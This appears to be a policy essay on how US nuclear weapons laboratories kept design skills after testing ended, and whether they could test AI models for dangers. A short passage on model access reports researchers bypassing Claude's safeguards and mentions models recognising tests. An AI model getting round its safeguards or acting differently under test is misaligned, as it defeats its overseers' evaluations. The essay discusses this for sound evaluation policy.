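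Designers used computer code to predict a weapon's yield (the energy it would release), then fired the device, measured the actual yield and adjusted the code. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield was within 25% of it. Even a perfect match did not prove the code right, because errors could cancel out and nobody could put instruments inside the bomb without spoiling it. But after seeing enough unexpected results, a designer knew which parts of the code to distrust.

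People at the weapons laboratories also learned their jobs by working on nuclear tests. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), an anthropologist's account of six years of research at Los Alamos, describes tests that took several years to prepare and involved hundreds of people, from physicists to crane operators. Newcomers worked beside experts and took on more responsibility as they learned. A senior designer compared this experience to the examinations that lawyers and doctors must pass, and wondered who would certify the experts now that testing had stopped.

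The laboratories had already stopped testing once, during a moratorium from 1958 to 1961. With no tests to contradict the codes, designers became too sure of them. Older staff remembered that people began to believe the codes completely, especially as experienced colleagues left. After testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, a fuel used in boosting, would affect ageing weapons.

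### Whether weapons can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, so a country could lose the skill. If designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to relearn much of the work by trial and error. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared the skill to riding a bicycle, which few people could teach with a list of instructions.

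One weapons designer said in an interview that they had tried to put design knowledge into a classified textbook but found it "too dynamic". Interviewees said new designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They estimated that the country had only 50 to 70 fully experienced designers in the late 1980s.

Making the weapons took judgement too. When a part arrived with a small scratch, the factory often asked a designer whether it mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. In one bonding process, people could tell when a metal surface was clean better by eye than with any instrument.

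The history of other programmes is less conclusive about whether people can copy a weapon from documents. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original had taken. However, it also had to create an industry to make plutonium. When Livermore opened in 1952, its staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the bomb. This was not a fair test of copying, though, because Livermore had deliberately chosen different designs.

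MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several objections. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. Future designers would know that a bomb is possible, and could learn some of the skills from work on nuclear power and conventional explosives. A crude bomb might need much less judgement than a modern American one. Some of the designers' testimony came from a campaign against a test ban, which gave them a reason to stress how much they needed tests.

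Opponents of a test ban feared the loss of tacit knowledge, while some supporters of disarmament welcomed it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) includes this loss among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse. Documents alone do seem insufficient to preserve the skill, but the argument does not establish how much practice, or which kind, is needed.

### What replaced the tests

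After testing stopped, the government gave the laboratories other ways to make predictions and check whether they were right. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission, reported that the programme's plans were based on about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave NNSA $19.1 billion for its weapons activities, which is more than twice as much after inflation, although much of it pays for new warheads and factories.

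Some of the money pays for subcritical experiments, in which scientists use explosives to compress plutonium underground in Nevada without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists have done more than 30 of these since 1997. The experiments show how plutonium, including decades-old plutonium, behaves under great pressure, but they don't produce the nuclear explosion that designers most need to understand.

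At Los Alamos, a machine called DARHT takes X-ray pictures of a mock primary as it collapses, with another heavy metal in place of the plutonium. Designers can check their predictions against these pictures, much as they once checked them against nuclear tests, but only for the first part of the explosion.

Livermore's National Ignition Facility does something similar for fusion. It aims 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15. It was the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than reached the target, though the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. The fuel released about as much energy as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT, a tiny fraction of a nuclear weapon's yield.

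Livermore had hoped to reach this goal by 2012, and its simulations had suggested that it could. The failure was embarrassing, but it probably improved the designers' judgement more than an early success would have, because they had to find out where their codes were wrong.

Computing has improved faster than the laboratories' other tools. In late 1996 a machine at Sandia became the first to do a trillion calculations a second. In November 2024 Livermore's El Capitan reached about 1.7 million trillion, so the laboratories' best speed had doubled roughly every 16 months. Designers check new codes against the records of old tests, which is useful but provides weak evidence when people have already adjusted the codes to fit those records. A code can match every past test and still be wrong about a weapon that has aged in a new way.

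Every year the directors of the three laboratories assess the weapons and report whether they need a nuclear test to settle any problem. So far they have not asked for one. Livermore and Los Alamos also review each other's work, and their rivalry gives each a reason to look hard for mistakes. An anthropologist quoted by Washington Monthly found that Los Alamos was the best place to hear about problems at Livermore.

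Reviewers can be wrong, and they can be ignored even when they are right. Around the end of the Cold War, Livermore wrongly concluded that a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, was unsafe. Years later, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was refurbishing the B61 bomb, reviewers from Livermore and the Air Force recommended delaying production for more tests. NNSA went ahead to keep to its schedule and agreed to further tests afterwards, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

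The laboratories also paired veterans with newcomers. Los Alamos set up a two-year course in weapons design that ends with a thesis and an oral examination by senior designers. At Sandia, about a dozen junior engineers at a time spend a year learning the laboratory's weapons work. Staff there have also videotaped veterans discussing old projects. Practice projects could draw political opposition. In 1998 Sandia cancelled a bomb-guidance project, which managers had defended as training, after critics accused it of evading limits on new weapons.

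### Whether the substitutes work

The United States has not lost the expertise to make nuclear weapons under stockpile stewardship. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* points out that, nearly 15 years after the last test, many of the most experienced designers had left but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons. It attributes this to the new working community that the laboratories had built around new problems, which it says mattered more than their archives. The anthropologist who did the study watched one retiree add notes to data from a 1980s test. The retiree said, "This is all in my head," and without the notes other people would not know what could distort the data.

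This is a good reply to the prediction that the skill would die out, but it does not prove that the skill is as good as before. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that senior managers admit confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement. The people who declare the stockpile reliable are therefore the same people whose expertise is in doubt, and without a test nobody can prove them wrong. Their confidence does not settle the question, since designers were also confident during the first moratorium.

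The laboratories have probably kept enough skill to look after familiar designs, because they practise that all the time. They are much less certain to be able to design a very different weapon. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the country must periodically exercise all its design, engineering and production skills, and that several administrations have given this too little priority. Some critics of the laboratories reply that maintaining old weapons does not require all the skills Cold War designers had.

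### An ageing workforce

None of the substitutes for testing would help if the laboratories stopped hiring, and in the 1990s they nearly did. The Chiles Commission found that the eight sites of the nuclear weapons complex had cut their total workforce by about 23% since 1993. Managers had avoided some dismissals by hiring few people and encouraging older workers to retire early. This was humane, but it left few younger workers to replace the veterans.

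From 1993 to 1996, the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. At Y-12, a factory in Tennessee that makes weapons parts, the weapons programme hired 60 people and lost more than 1,200. People aged 45 to 65 made up between a third and a half of the workforce at five of the eight sites.

The commission spoke to more than 1,000 employees and received 5,733 completed surveys. Many people doubted that the government would stay committed to their work or that their site would stay open. The commission concluded that the programme was "not in crisis" but needed to act soon. Its 12 recommendations included a detailed hiring plan, a reserve of former employees who could return in an emergency, and more freedom for contractors to set pay, which suggests that some government limits on pay applied even at contractor-run laboratories.

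In December 1993 the board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites formally recommended action to keep access to weapons expertise. It did not close the matter until April 1999, according to the Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) still found "deep morale and personnel problems".

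In 2005, the designers still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service could all have fitted in one bus, and most of them could have retired the next day, according to Linton Brooks, then the head of NNSA, in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. Twenty-one years later, few can still be there. A designer who started at 28 and had ten years' experience at the last test would now be 72, and one who started at 28 in the month of that test would be 62. Nearly all of today's designers must therefore have learned the work under stewardship, from people who had tested weapons or from people those veterans trained.

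### Fogbank

The best-documented loss of skill happened at a factory, Y-12, which made Fogbank in the 1980s. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Y-12 stopped production and later dismantled the Fogbank plant except for a small pilot facility. When NNSA began refurbishing the W76 in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

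NNSA recognised the danger and had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant two years early to leave time for mistakes, practise in the pilot facility in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. GAO describes how each part of the plan went wrong:

- The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules that the W76 manager had no authority to settle.
- Work in the pilot facility lapsed after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons, and later resumed on a smaller scale than planned.
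- NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident of making Fogbank again, having done so before. Its computer models could not yet prove that the substitute would work, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests.

In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

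Los Alamos later found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential and that the modern process removed it. The original workers had not known it mattered, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing would have left it out.

Critics dispute how much of this was due to lost skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed poor planning and management at least as much as a lack of trained workers. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009), agreed that NNSA had managed the work badly but considered the problem solved. Solving it did not fix the whole programme. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the National Nuclear Security Administration's W76 Nuclear Warhead Refurbishment* (2012) still found significant delays in production.

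Both explanations seem right. The lost knowledge made the work risky, and bad management used up the time NNSA had set aside to recover it. The $69 million was only about 2% of a programme NNSA then expected to cost $3.1 billion, so a rich agency could afford to relearn the process. But NNSA had known since 2000 that it lacked the knowledge, and still needed eight years to deliver a warhead.

### Plutonium pits

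The loss of pit production was much more serious. A pit is the plutonium core of a primary. During the Cold War the Rocky Flats plant near Denver could make more than 1,000 a year. The plant stopped making them in 1989, after federal agents raided it while investigating environmental crimes, and never started again.

Los Alamos, which had always made a few pits for experiments, took over the work. It made a pit to the required standard in 2003, and in 2007 the stockpile received its first new pit in 18 years. The laboratory had made about 30 by the early 2010s. In 2013 it halted most work in its plutonium building because of safety problems, and it took several years to resume fully. On 1 October 2024 NNSA approved the first new pit for its next warhead, the W87-1. The law requires the capacity to make 80 pits a year by 2030, but NNSA has acknowledged it will miss that date.

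Lost skill is only part of the explanation. The country had thousands of spare pits from dismantled weapons, and a scientific review in 2006 concluded that most types would last at least a century, so presidents and Congress had little reason to hurry. Plutonium work also needs special buildings and strict safety rules. Still, the country went from making more than 1,000 pits a year at a factory to barely being able to make any, even though every president in those years wanted to keep nuclear weapons.

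### The president's statement of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does such work, and that later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what the president meant. A few days after the announcement, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

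The United States is not known to have set off a nuclear explosion since then. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear test of a kind that China is accused of conducting in secret. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two countries were talking about letting each other visit nuclear sites.

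A return to full testing would show how good the designers' predictions still are. But experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that other countries would then test too and catch up on what the United States already knows. Conducting a test also requires skills that the laboratories have practiced even less than design. In the late 1990s, a senior engineer at Los Alamos was already worried that younger colleagues might not be able to conduct one.

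### What carries over to AI

AI testers have a big advantage over weapons designers because they can practise every day. A tester can guess whether a model will manage a task, run the test, and learn the answer within hours. Stewardship was designed to cope with a ban on the weapons designers' central experiment, and AI testers face no such ban.

AI testers face a milder version of the problem weapons designers have had since nuclear testing stopped in 1992. Even before then, designers rarely tested a complete weapon in realistic conditions. The United States only once fired a ballistic missile with a live warhead and let it explode, in 1962. AI testers also rely on partial evidence, because they can grade a model's advice about a bomb but cannot watch someone build one. A benchmark that nobody checks against real events could make them overconfident, much as computer codes made weapons designers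 overconfident between 1958 and 1961.

A more important difference is that AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons do. Most American warheads are decades-old designs, and the physics has not changed, so data from a 1985 test are still valuable. Suppose that a weapons team's knowledge goes out of date at 1% a year and an AI team's at 10% a month. The weapons team would still have 74% of its knowledge after 30 years (0.99^30), while the AI team would have 28% after one year (0.9^12). These rates are invented, but they show why an archive worth billions to a weapons laboratory would be worth little to an AI tester. If an AI team stopped work for a year, its tests would no longer suit the current models.

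The government also has a monopoly on weapons design. If its laboratories lost the ability to design a warhead, no American company could teach it to them. AI companies, however, employ many people who can test a model, so the government could in principle hire people to replace most of the testing skill it lost. The exception is the ability to judge a model's answers against nuclear secrets. Only a few people can have this ability, and they could stop practising for years without anyone outside noticing. In both respects, it closely resembles the ability to make Fogbank.

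The lesson of stewardship is that experts need regular work to keep their skills. NNSA should have its experts test each important new model even when they expect a dull result, because a team that tests only when it expects an alarming one will be out of practice. It should also support less prestigious jobs. Weapons designers received supercomputers and a giant laser while the people who made Fogbank retired. An AI programme could make the same mistake by keeping its weapons scientists and losing the engineers who know how to run a company's model on a classified network. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the schedule if reviewers find a problem, an authority nobody used for the B61.

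The stewardship programme succeeded with billions of dollars a year and a task that the laboratories regarded as their reason to exist, so its success does not mean that a weapons laboratory will preserve any skill it is given. AI testing has had only a tiny fraction of that money. Fogbank and pit production had the same nuclear mission and political support, but they lapsed when nobody needed the product for a while. A small AI team in a weapons laboratory would be at greater risk of losing its expertise this way than the weapon designers were.

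## Which new missions the laboratories kept after the Cold War

Testing AI models for dangers would be a new job for the weapons laboratories, but they have taken on new work before. By the early 1990s they had thousands of scientists, no nuclear tests and hardly any new weapons to design, so their managers looked for other work that could use the same people and computers. A simple explanation for why only some of these missions lasted is that a mission survives if it helps with a laboratory's main work or if another sponsor wants to pay for it, and fades if it depends on one administration's programme. Four cases give a rough test of this explanation.

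### The Galvin report

The Clinton administration wanted the laboratories to help American industry. In papers for an outside review, the Department of Energy (1994) listed technology partnerships for "Enhancing National Competitiveness" alongside energy, basic research, national security and the environment.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995) was sceptical of new missions. It is usually called the Galvin report, after Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola who led the 23-member task force. The task force wanted the department to keep the ten laboratories it studied but make them smaller. The laboratories would concentrate on national security, energy, the environment and fundamental science, and quit other areas, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DOE URGED TO FINE TUNE NATIONAL LABORATORY PROGRAMS*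 (1995). AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995) quotes the task force's observation that the laboratories seemed to believe they could play an "extraordinarily broad role" in science.

A month later, GAO, the government's auditor, also complained that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions. But its report, *Department of Energy* (1995), pointed to a different consequence, that the department had underused the laboratories' talents on complex national problems. Others proposed new missions such as industrial competitiveness. *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the result of all these studies a "mountain of incompatible recommendations".

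Both sides had a reasonable case. A laboratory with physicists, engineers and very fast computers can take on problems that are too big for a university department, and varied work may help it keep good people between weapons projects. But outside work distracts managers and makes the laboratories compete with universities and companies for the same money. Nobody really settled the argument. Clinton decided in September 1995 to keep all three weapons laboratories, and Congress decided in each budget whether to fund their new missions.

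### Four additions

A 1989 law let the contractor-run laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies. The laboratory and the company share the work, and the laboratory contributes staff and equipment but may not give the company money. By the mid-1990s the Energy Department's weapons budget paid roughly $200 million a year for the laboratories' share. Many of the Republicans who won control of Congress in November 1994 considered this a subsidy for business, and Congress cut the money sharply over the next few years. The weapons laboratories also needed the work less by then, because they were busy with stockpile stewardship.

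The agreements themselves survived because the law authorizing them remained in force. In 1997 a group of companies led by Intel promised $250 million over three years for Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley to help develop a method for printing computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Manufacturers now use this method for the most advanced chips.

The Department of Energy and its predecessors had studied how radiation damages genes since the 1940s. In 1986 the department proposed sequencing the whole human genome, partly to find such damage. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon joined and outspent it. The department's spending on the project peaked at about $90 million in 2002, when NIH was spending nearly four times as much. Livermore, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley pooled their work in the Joint Genome Institute, which sequenced three human chromosomes. After scientists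 finished sequencing the human genome in 2003, the institute turned to plants and microbes that matter for energy and the environment.

Livermore and Los Alamos were working on detectors for biological attacks before the anthrax letters of 2001. They built a system for the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, and in 2003 the government used a similar design for BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities. Congress had by then moved the Energy Department's biological defence research to the new Department of Homeland Security, which spent roughly $100 million a year on BioWatch at its peak. The samplers had detected dangerous microbes 149 times by 2014, but none was an attack. Homeland Security cancelled a more automated version that year and kept the existing samplers.

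Climate modelling grew out of the laboratories' skill at simulating how heat and gases move. A Livermore physicist built one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere around 1960, and Los Alamos later wrote ocean and sea-ice models that other research centres adopted. The Energy Department had reason to fund this work because most carbon dioxide emissions come from producing and using energy. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed a 43% cut to the research programme that pays for the models, but Congress increased the programme's budget by about 10%. In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed cutting it by more than half, so its future is less secure.

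| Addition | Main sponsor | Money at the peak | Later course | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADAs with industry | Energy Department's weapons budget | Roughly $200 million a year, mid-1990s | Subsidy shrank; agreements continued | Tied to one administration's industrial policy, but with a law behind the agreements |
| Human genome | Energy Department's biology office, beside NIH | About $90 million, 2002 | Moved on to plants and microbes | Link to radiation research, then to energy |
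| Biological detection | Homeland Security | Roughly $100 million a year for all of BioWatch, around 2011 | Continued, under another department | A new sponsor with its own mission |
| Climate modelling | Energy Department's science office | Roughly $100 million a year, early 2020s | Continued, but under threat | Link to energy, and support in Congress |

### How well the explanation fits

The four cases mostly fit this pattern. The industrial subsidy, which was closely associated with one president's policy, declined most clearly. The other three additions each had either a link to existing work or a sponsor with its own reason to pay.

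This explanation is easy to fit to the cases afterwards, though, because almost any work can count as part of a laboratory's core mission if described generously. A critic in 1986 could have called genome research a clear departure from that mission. Four cases are also too few to separate the effect of the mission from the effect of a friendly committee in Congress.

The biological detection mission survived, but the weapons laboratories did not keep control of it. The Department of Homeland Security decided what to buy, opened its own biodefence laboratory in Maryland and relied on public health laboratories for much of the daily testing. This matters for AI because an outside sponsor can keep a mission going while moving much of the work elsewhere.

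Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge has an obvious link to the weapons laboratories' main work. Testing them for deception would probably need a sponsor with its own money, because it has no such obvious link. Congress has since written a similar distinction into law.

### Section 3117

Congress passed an annual defence authorisation act in December 2025. One provision, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, is the source of the rule that confines the NNSA's AI spending to its nuclear security missions. The limit covers three things:

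- research and development on AI
- programmes that develop AI or manage its use
- the computers and supporting infrastructure for either.

It applies to fiscal year 2026 and every later year, so it will remain in force until Congress changes it.

The section does not define "nuclear security missions". Testing whether a chatbot could help someone build a bomb almost certainly qualifies, because the NNSA is responsible for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and countering nuclear terrorism. Testing whether an AI agent could take control of a nuclear facility probably qualifies too.

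The section has two exceptions. It does not stop Congress or the president from setting up a lasting national security AI programme elsewhere in the Energy Department or in another agency. Agencies outside the department may also use NNSA resources, including the weapons laboratories, for such a programme. They must pay the full cost, including infrastructure and utilities, and the work must not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission.

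Paying the full cost of laboratory staff can strain a small agency's budget. If the Commerce centre used ten Livermore researchers for a year at $500,000 each, including salary, buildings, electricity and secure computing, it would owe $5 million, half of its $10 million budget. Borrowing experts through TRAINS is cheap partly because their own employers keep paying them. On a strict reading, the NNSA could not use its AI money to lend a Los Alamos chemist for a test involving nerve agents, but Pacific Northwest could lend one because it belongs to the Office of Science.

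The exception for outside users does not mention other parts of the Energy Department. But the limit applies only to the NNSA's money, so the department's energy cybersecurity office can presumably still pay Livermore to run testbeds like Mjölnir. Los Alamos studied novices and AI in biology with its discretionary research budget, much of which comes from a charge on the laboratory's NNSA projects. The section does not specify whether the limit applies to the laboratories' discretionary spending when the money comes from such charges.

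### A general centre for AI risk

Under Section 3117, the weapons laboratories could still become the government's general centre for AI risk, but somebody other than the NNSA would have to pay for most of the work. The nuclear part could draw on the NNSA's large and steady budget, while tests for biological risks, loss of control or effects on jobs would need separate funding every year. That removes much of the financial advantage of housing those tests in a weapons laboratory.

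The condition about interference also means that if Los Alamos needed its classified computers for an urgent warhead problem, an outside agency's AI tests would have to wait, even if a company planned to release its model the following week.

Congress could override this limit in the bills that would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, either by exempting the programme or, better, by funding it separately. Without separate funds, Hawley and Blumenthal's broad programme would have to rely on other parts of the department. The narrower ATOMIC Act fits the existing rule much more easily because it deals with nuclear risks.

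The limit may slightly protect the testing of AI models for nuclear risks, because an Energy Secretary would have trouble lawfully spending the NNSA's AI money on a project unrelated to nuclear security. But the section sets no minimum for risk testing, so the NNSA could spend all of the money on AI tools for designing weapons.

### What the Genesis Mission funds

The largest recent addition to the laboratories' work is the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in research that President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) plans a shared platform that combines the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and lists cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) as one way to work with companies. The order committed no money, as the American Institute of Physics noted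 at the time.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI in science, largely at national laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It then invited proposals for a further $293 million. Small teams could receive $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to show that AI would improve a piece of research, and larger teams could receive $6 million to $15 million over three years.

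In July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) listed 278 winning projects. National laboratories led 87 and universities 168. The largest, at $60 million, aims to make nuclear power stations quicker to build and cheaper to run. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). In October the department added 12 of the larger awards, worth $159 million, and put the first year's total at 297 projects.

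### Whether Genesis includes risk evaluation

There is very little sign of AI evaluation becoming a laboratory mission. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* describes 33 national challenges, none of which is about testing AI models for danger. Nine concern security threats, and several would use AI to design weapons parts, trace nuclear material or detect biological attacks. The closest to AI evaluation is a project to understand software that nobody can currently verify, but it would use AI to inspect other programs.

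The platform does have teams called "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security", according to a chart in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). They build reusable software for the scientific teams. Their work might produce useful testing methods, but the chart does not show what they evaluate, and checking whether a model predicts the strength of an alloy would also count as evaluation.

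The security rules in the order that launched Genesis are about protecting data and vetting users. The annual report it requires covers the platform, its users, scientific results and partnerships, but not dangerous abilities in the models. Genesis may still help AI testers indirectly by giving laboratories better computers.

### Genesis after one year

By November 2026 about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. But both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, according to Wilkinson (2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. For now, the department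 is running on the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

The House Appropriations Committee still proposed $125 million more for the Office of Science and increased support for AI, including Genesis. The dispute is partly about what other research would lose. The White House's request raised the total for the department's science offices by only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Unless the new office took over existing programmes, most of its $1.2 billion would have had to come from other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, has disputed reports that the department is already diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

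The four older cases suggest that parts of Genesis will outlast the national programme. AI tools for weapons design serve the NNSA's core mission, and the NNSA pays for its share separately. Tools that save a physicist months of work will probably also find a sponsor, even if the next president renames the programme. Biden's FASST initiative had similar aims, so the idea has arguably already survived one change of president. The national programme, with its own director and brand, is more vulnerable because it still depends on an executive order.

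Gil seems to recognise this. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he says the work needs more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law establishing Genesis to survive future political changes. A year after its launch, Genesis had neither the $1.2 billion nor the law.

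## Whether the laboratories can keep AI specialists and access to models

The government owns the laboratories' buildings and secure computers, and Congress sets their budgets. But AI companies own the most advanced models and employ many of the people who understand them best. A weapons laboratory could keep its nuclear mission for decades and still become unable to test AI if its specialists left for better-paid jobs or it lost access to the models.

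### Counting the specialists

It is hard to tell how many laboratory employees could test a frontier model, or how many of them leave each year, because NNSA's yearly plan for the stockpile divides the laboratories' workforce into broad occupations, such as scientists and engineers. The Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had not even defined who belonged to its AI workforce.

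The number of people who use AI at a laboratory is a poor measure of its AI expertise. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Livermore would offer Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000, for research in fields including nuclear deterrence and materials science. Most of them probably learned to get useful answers from a model, which is a different skill from finding out what harm it could do.

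### Pay, clearances and citizenship

Pay is the laboratories' most obvious weakness. AI companies commonly advertise salaries of $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares, for experienced researchers, while the weapons laboratories have advertised senior AI posts at roughly $150,000 to $250,000. The contractors that run the laboratories do not have to follow federal pay scales, but the Energy Department still funds and reviews the salaries they offer.

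The Commerce centre can offer even less. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and the House bill to authorise the centre would let it hire only 15 technical experts outside the normal rules. UK AISI has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, also well below what AI companies pay. It still recruited people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some good people will evidently take a pay cut for work they consider important.

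Clearances make it slower to replace testers who leave. A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024 and 2025, and the Energy Department's Q clearance requires a similar background investigation. Suppose a team of 20 loses a quarter of its testers each year, and each replacement takes four months to recruit and another eight to clear. Each departure then leaves a gap of a year, so on average five of the 20 posts have nobody who can do classified work. Without the wait for clearances, fewer than two posts would be empty on average (5 × 4/12).

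A laboratory can give newcomers unclassified work while they wait for clearances, or hire people who already have them. But AI companies also want people with clearances. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network, it stressed that its own cleared staff would be involved. A clearance that the government paid for can therefore make a tester more attractive to a company.

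The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank, used the country of first degree to estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China and 37% from the United States. Since April 2025, a law has also barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver.

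Some national laboratories can hire foreign AI specialists more easily than a civilian institute can. The Commerce centre's permanent jobs are federal and normally go only to US citizens, although NIST can host foreign scientists as guest researchers. A contractor-run laboratory that does mostly open research, such as Lawrence Berkeley, can employ a foreign AI researcher directly. Berkeley was also a founding member of TRAINS, so a national laboratory that does not design weapons may be the government's easiest way to use a foreign specialist.

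### What attracts people to a laboratory

A weapons laboratory can offer AI specialists problems that no company may legally work on alone, and it is one of the few places where they can compare a model's answers with real weapons data. Jobs there are fairly secure, but Livermore laid off more than 400 permanent employees in 2008, soon after a new contractor took over.

The laboratories' computers are less of a draw for AI specialists than they used to be. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs OpenAI's models, has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU processors, according to NNSA (2025). The AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia chips, roughly 40 times as many. Someone who wants to train the largest models has to work for a company. Testing needs far less computing than training, so the laboratories' smaller computers should matter less to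 testers, as long as the laboratories can get the models.

### Four ways to reach a model

Government testers can reach a model in four main ways, and the company gives up more control with each.

| Form of access | What the tester can do | What the company usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Ask unclassified questions, as a customer would | The safeguards, the updates and the power to close the account |
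| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | See what the model can do when it does not refuse | The computers, and the choice of which version to share |
| Copy on a government network | Ask classified questions and keep the answers secret | Some control over safeguards and updates, depending on the contract |
| The weights | Study the inside of the model, retrain it and repeat any test | Legal rights, but little practical control |

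If a model refuses to write malware through the ordinary interface, the tester can't tell whether it is able to. This matters because people find ways around safeguards. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. A tester with a safeguards-off version could have measured that skill without finding a way around the safeguards.

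Testers can ask classified questions of a model copy that runs on a government network, which is why NNSA used one to red-team Claude. But the company can still largely control a model that runs on a classified system. OpenAI said publicly that under its Pentagon agreement it would keep "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the filters and other protections around the model, and would provide the model through the cloud. If a company changed its filters between two tests, a tester could mistake the effect for a change in the model.

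With a model's weights, testers could look inside it for signs that it recognises a test, or train it to stop refusing requests. They could also keep an old version to compare with a new one. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department demand weights from companies. Testers can now count on having them only for open-weight models.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos began using its Venado supercomputer in 2024 for open science, including research on new materials and disease. In 2025 the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, and on 28 August NNSA announced that the machine was running OpenAI's o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories share Venado.

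The models run on Venado's own processors, so the weights are presumably on the machine in some form. The announcement does not mention the weights or suggest that laboratory staff may examine or retrain the models. Most of the uses it describes are scientific, such as studying how plutonium ages and designing experiments. One use, "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", might include testing AI models, but the announcement gives no details.

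A company can't easily withdraw an isolated copy of a model or see what people ask it. But the laboratories don't automatically receive new versions. By June 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 Sol, which it initially offered only to customers the government had approved. Even a very thorough test of an o-series model would reveal little about its successors. The laboratories therefore still depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the models that matter most.

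### The order to stop using Claude

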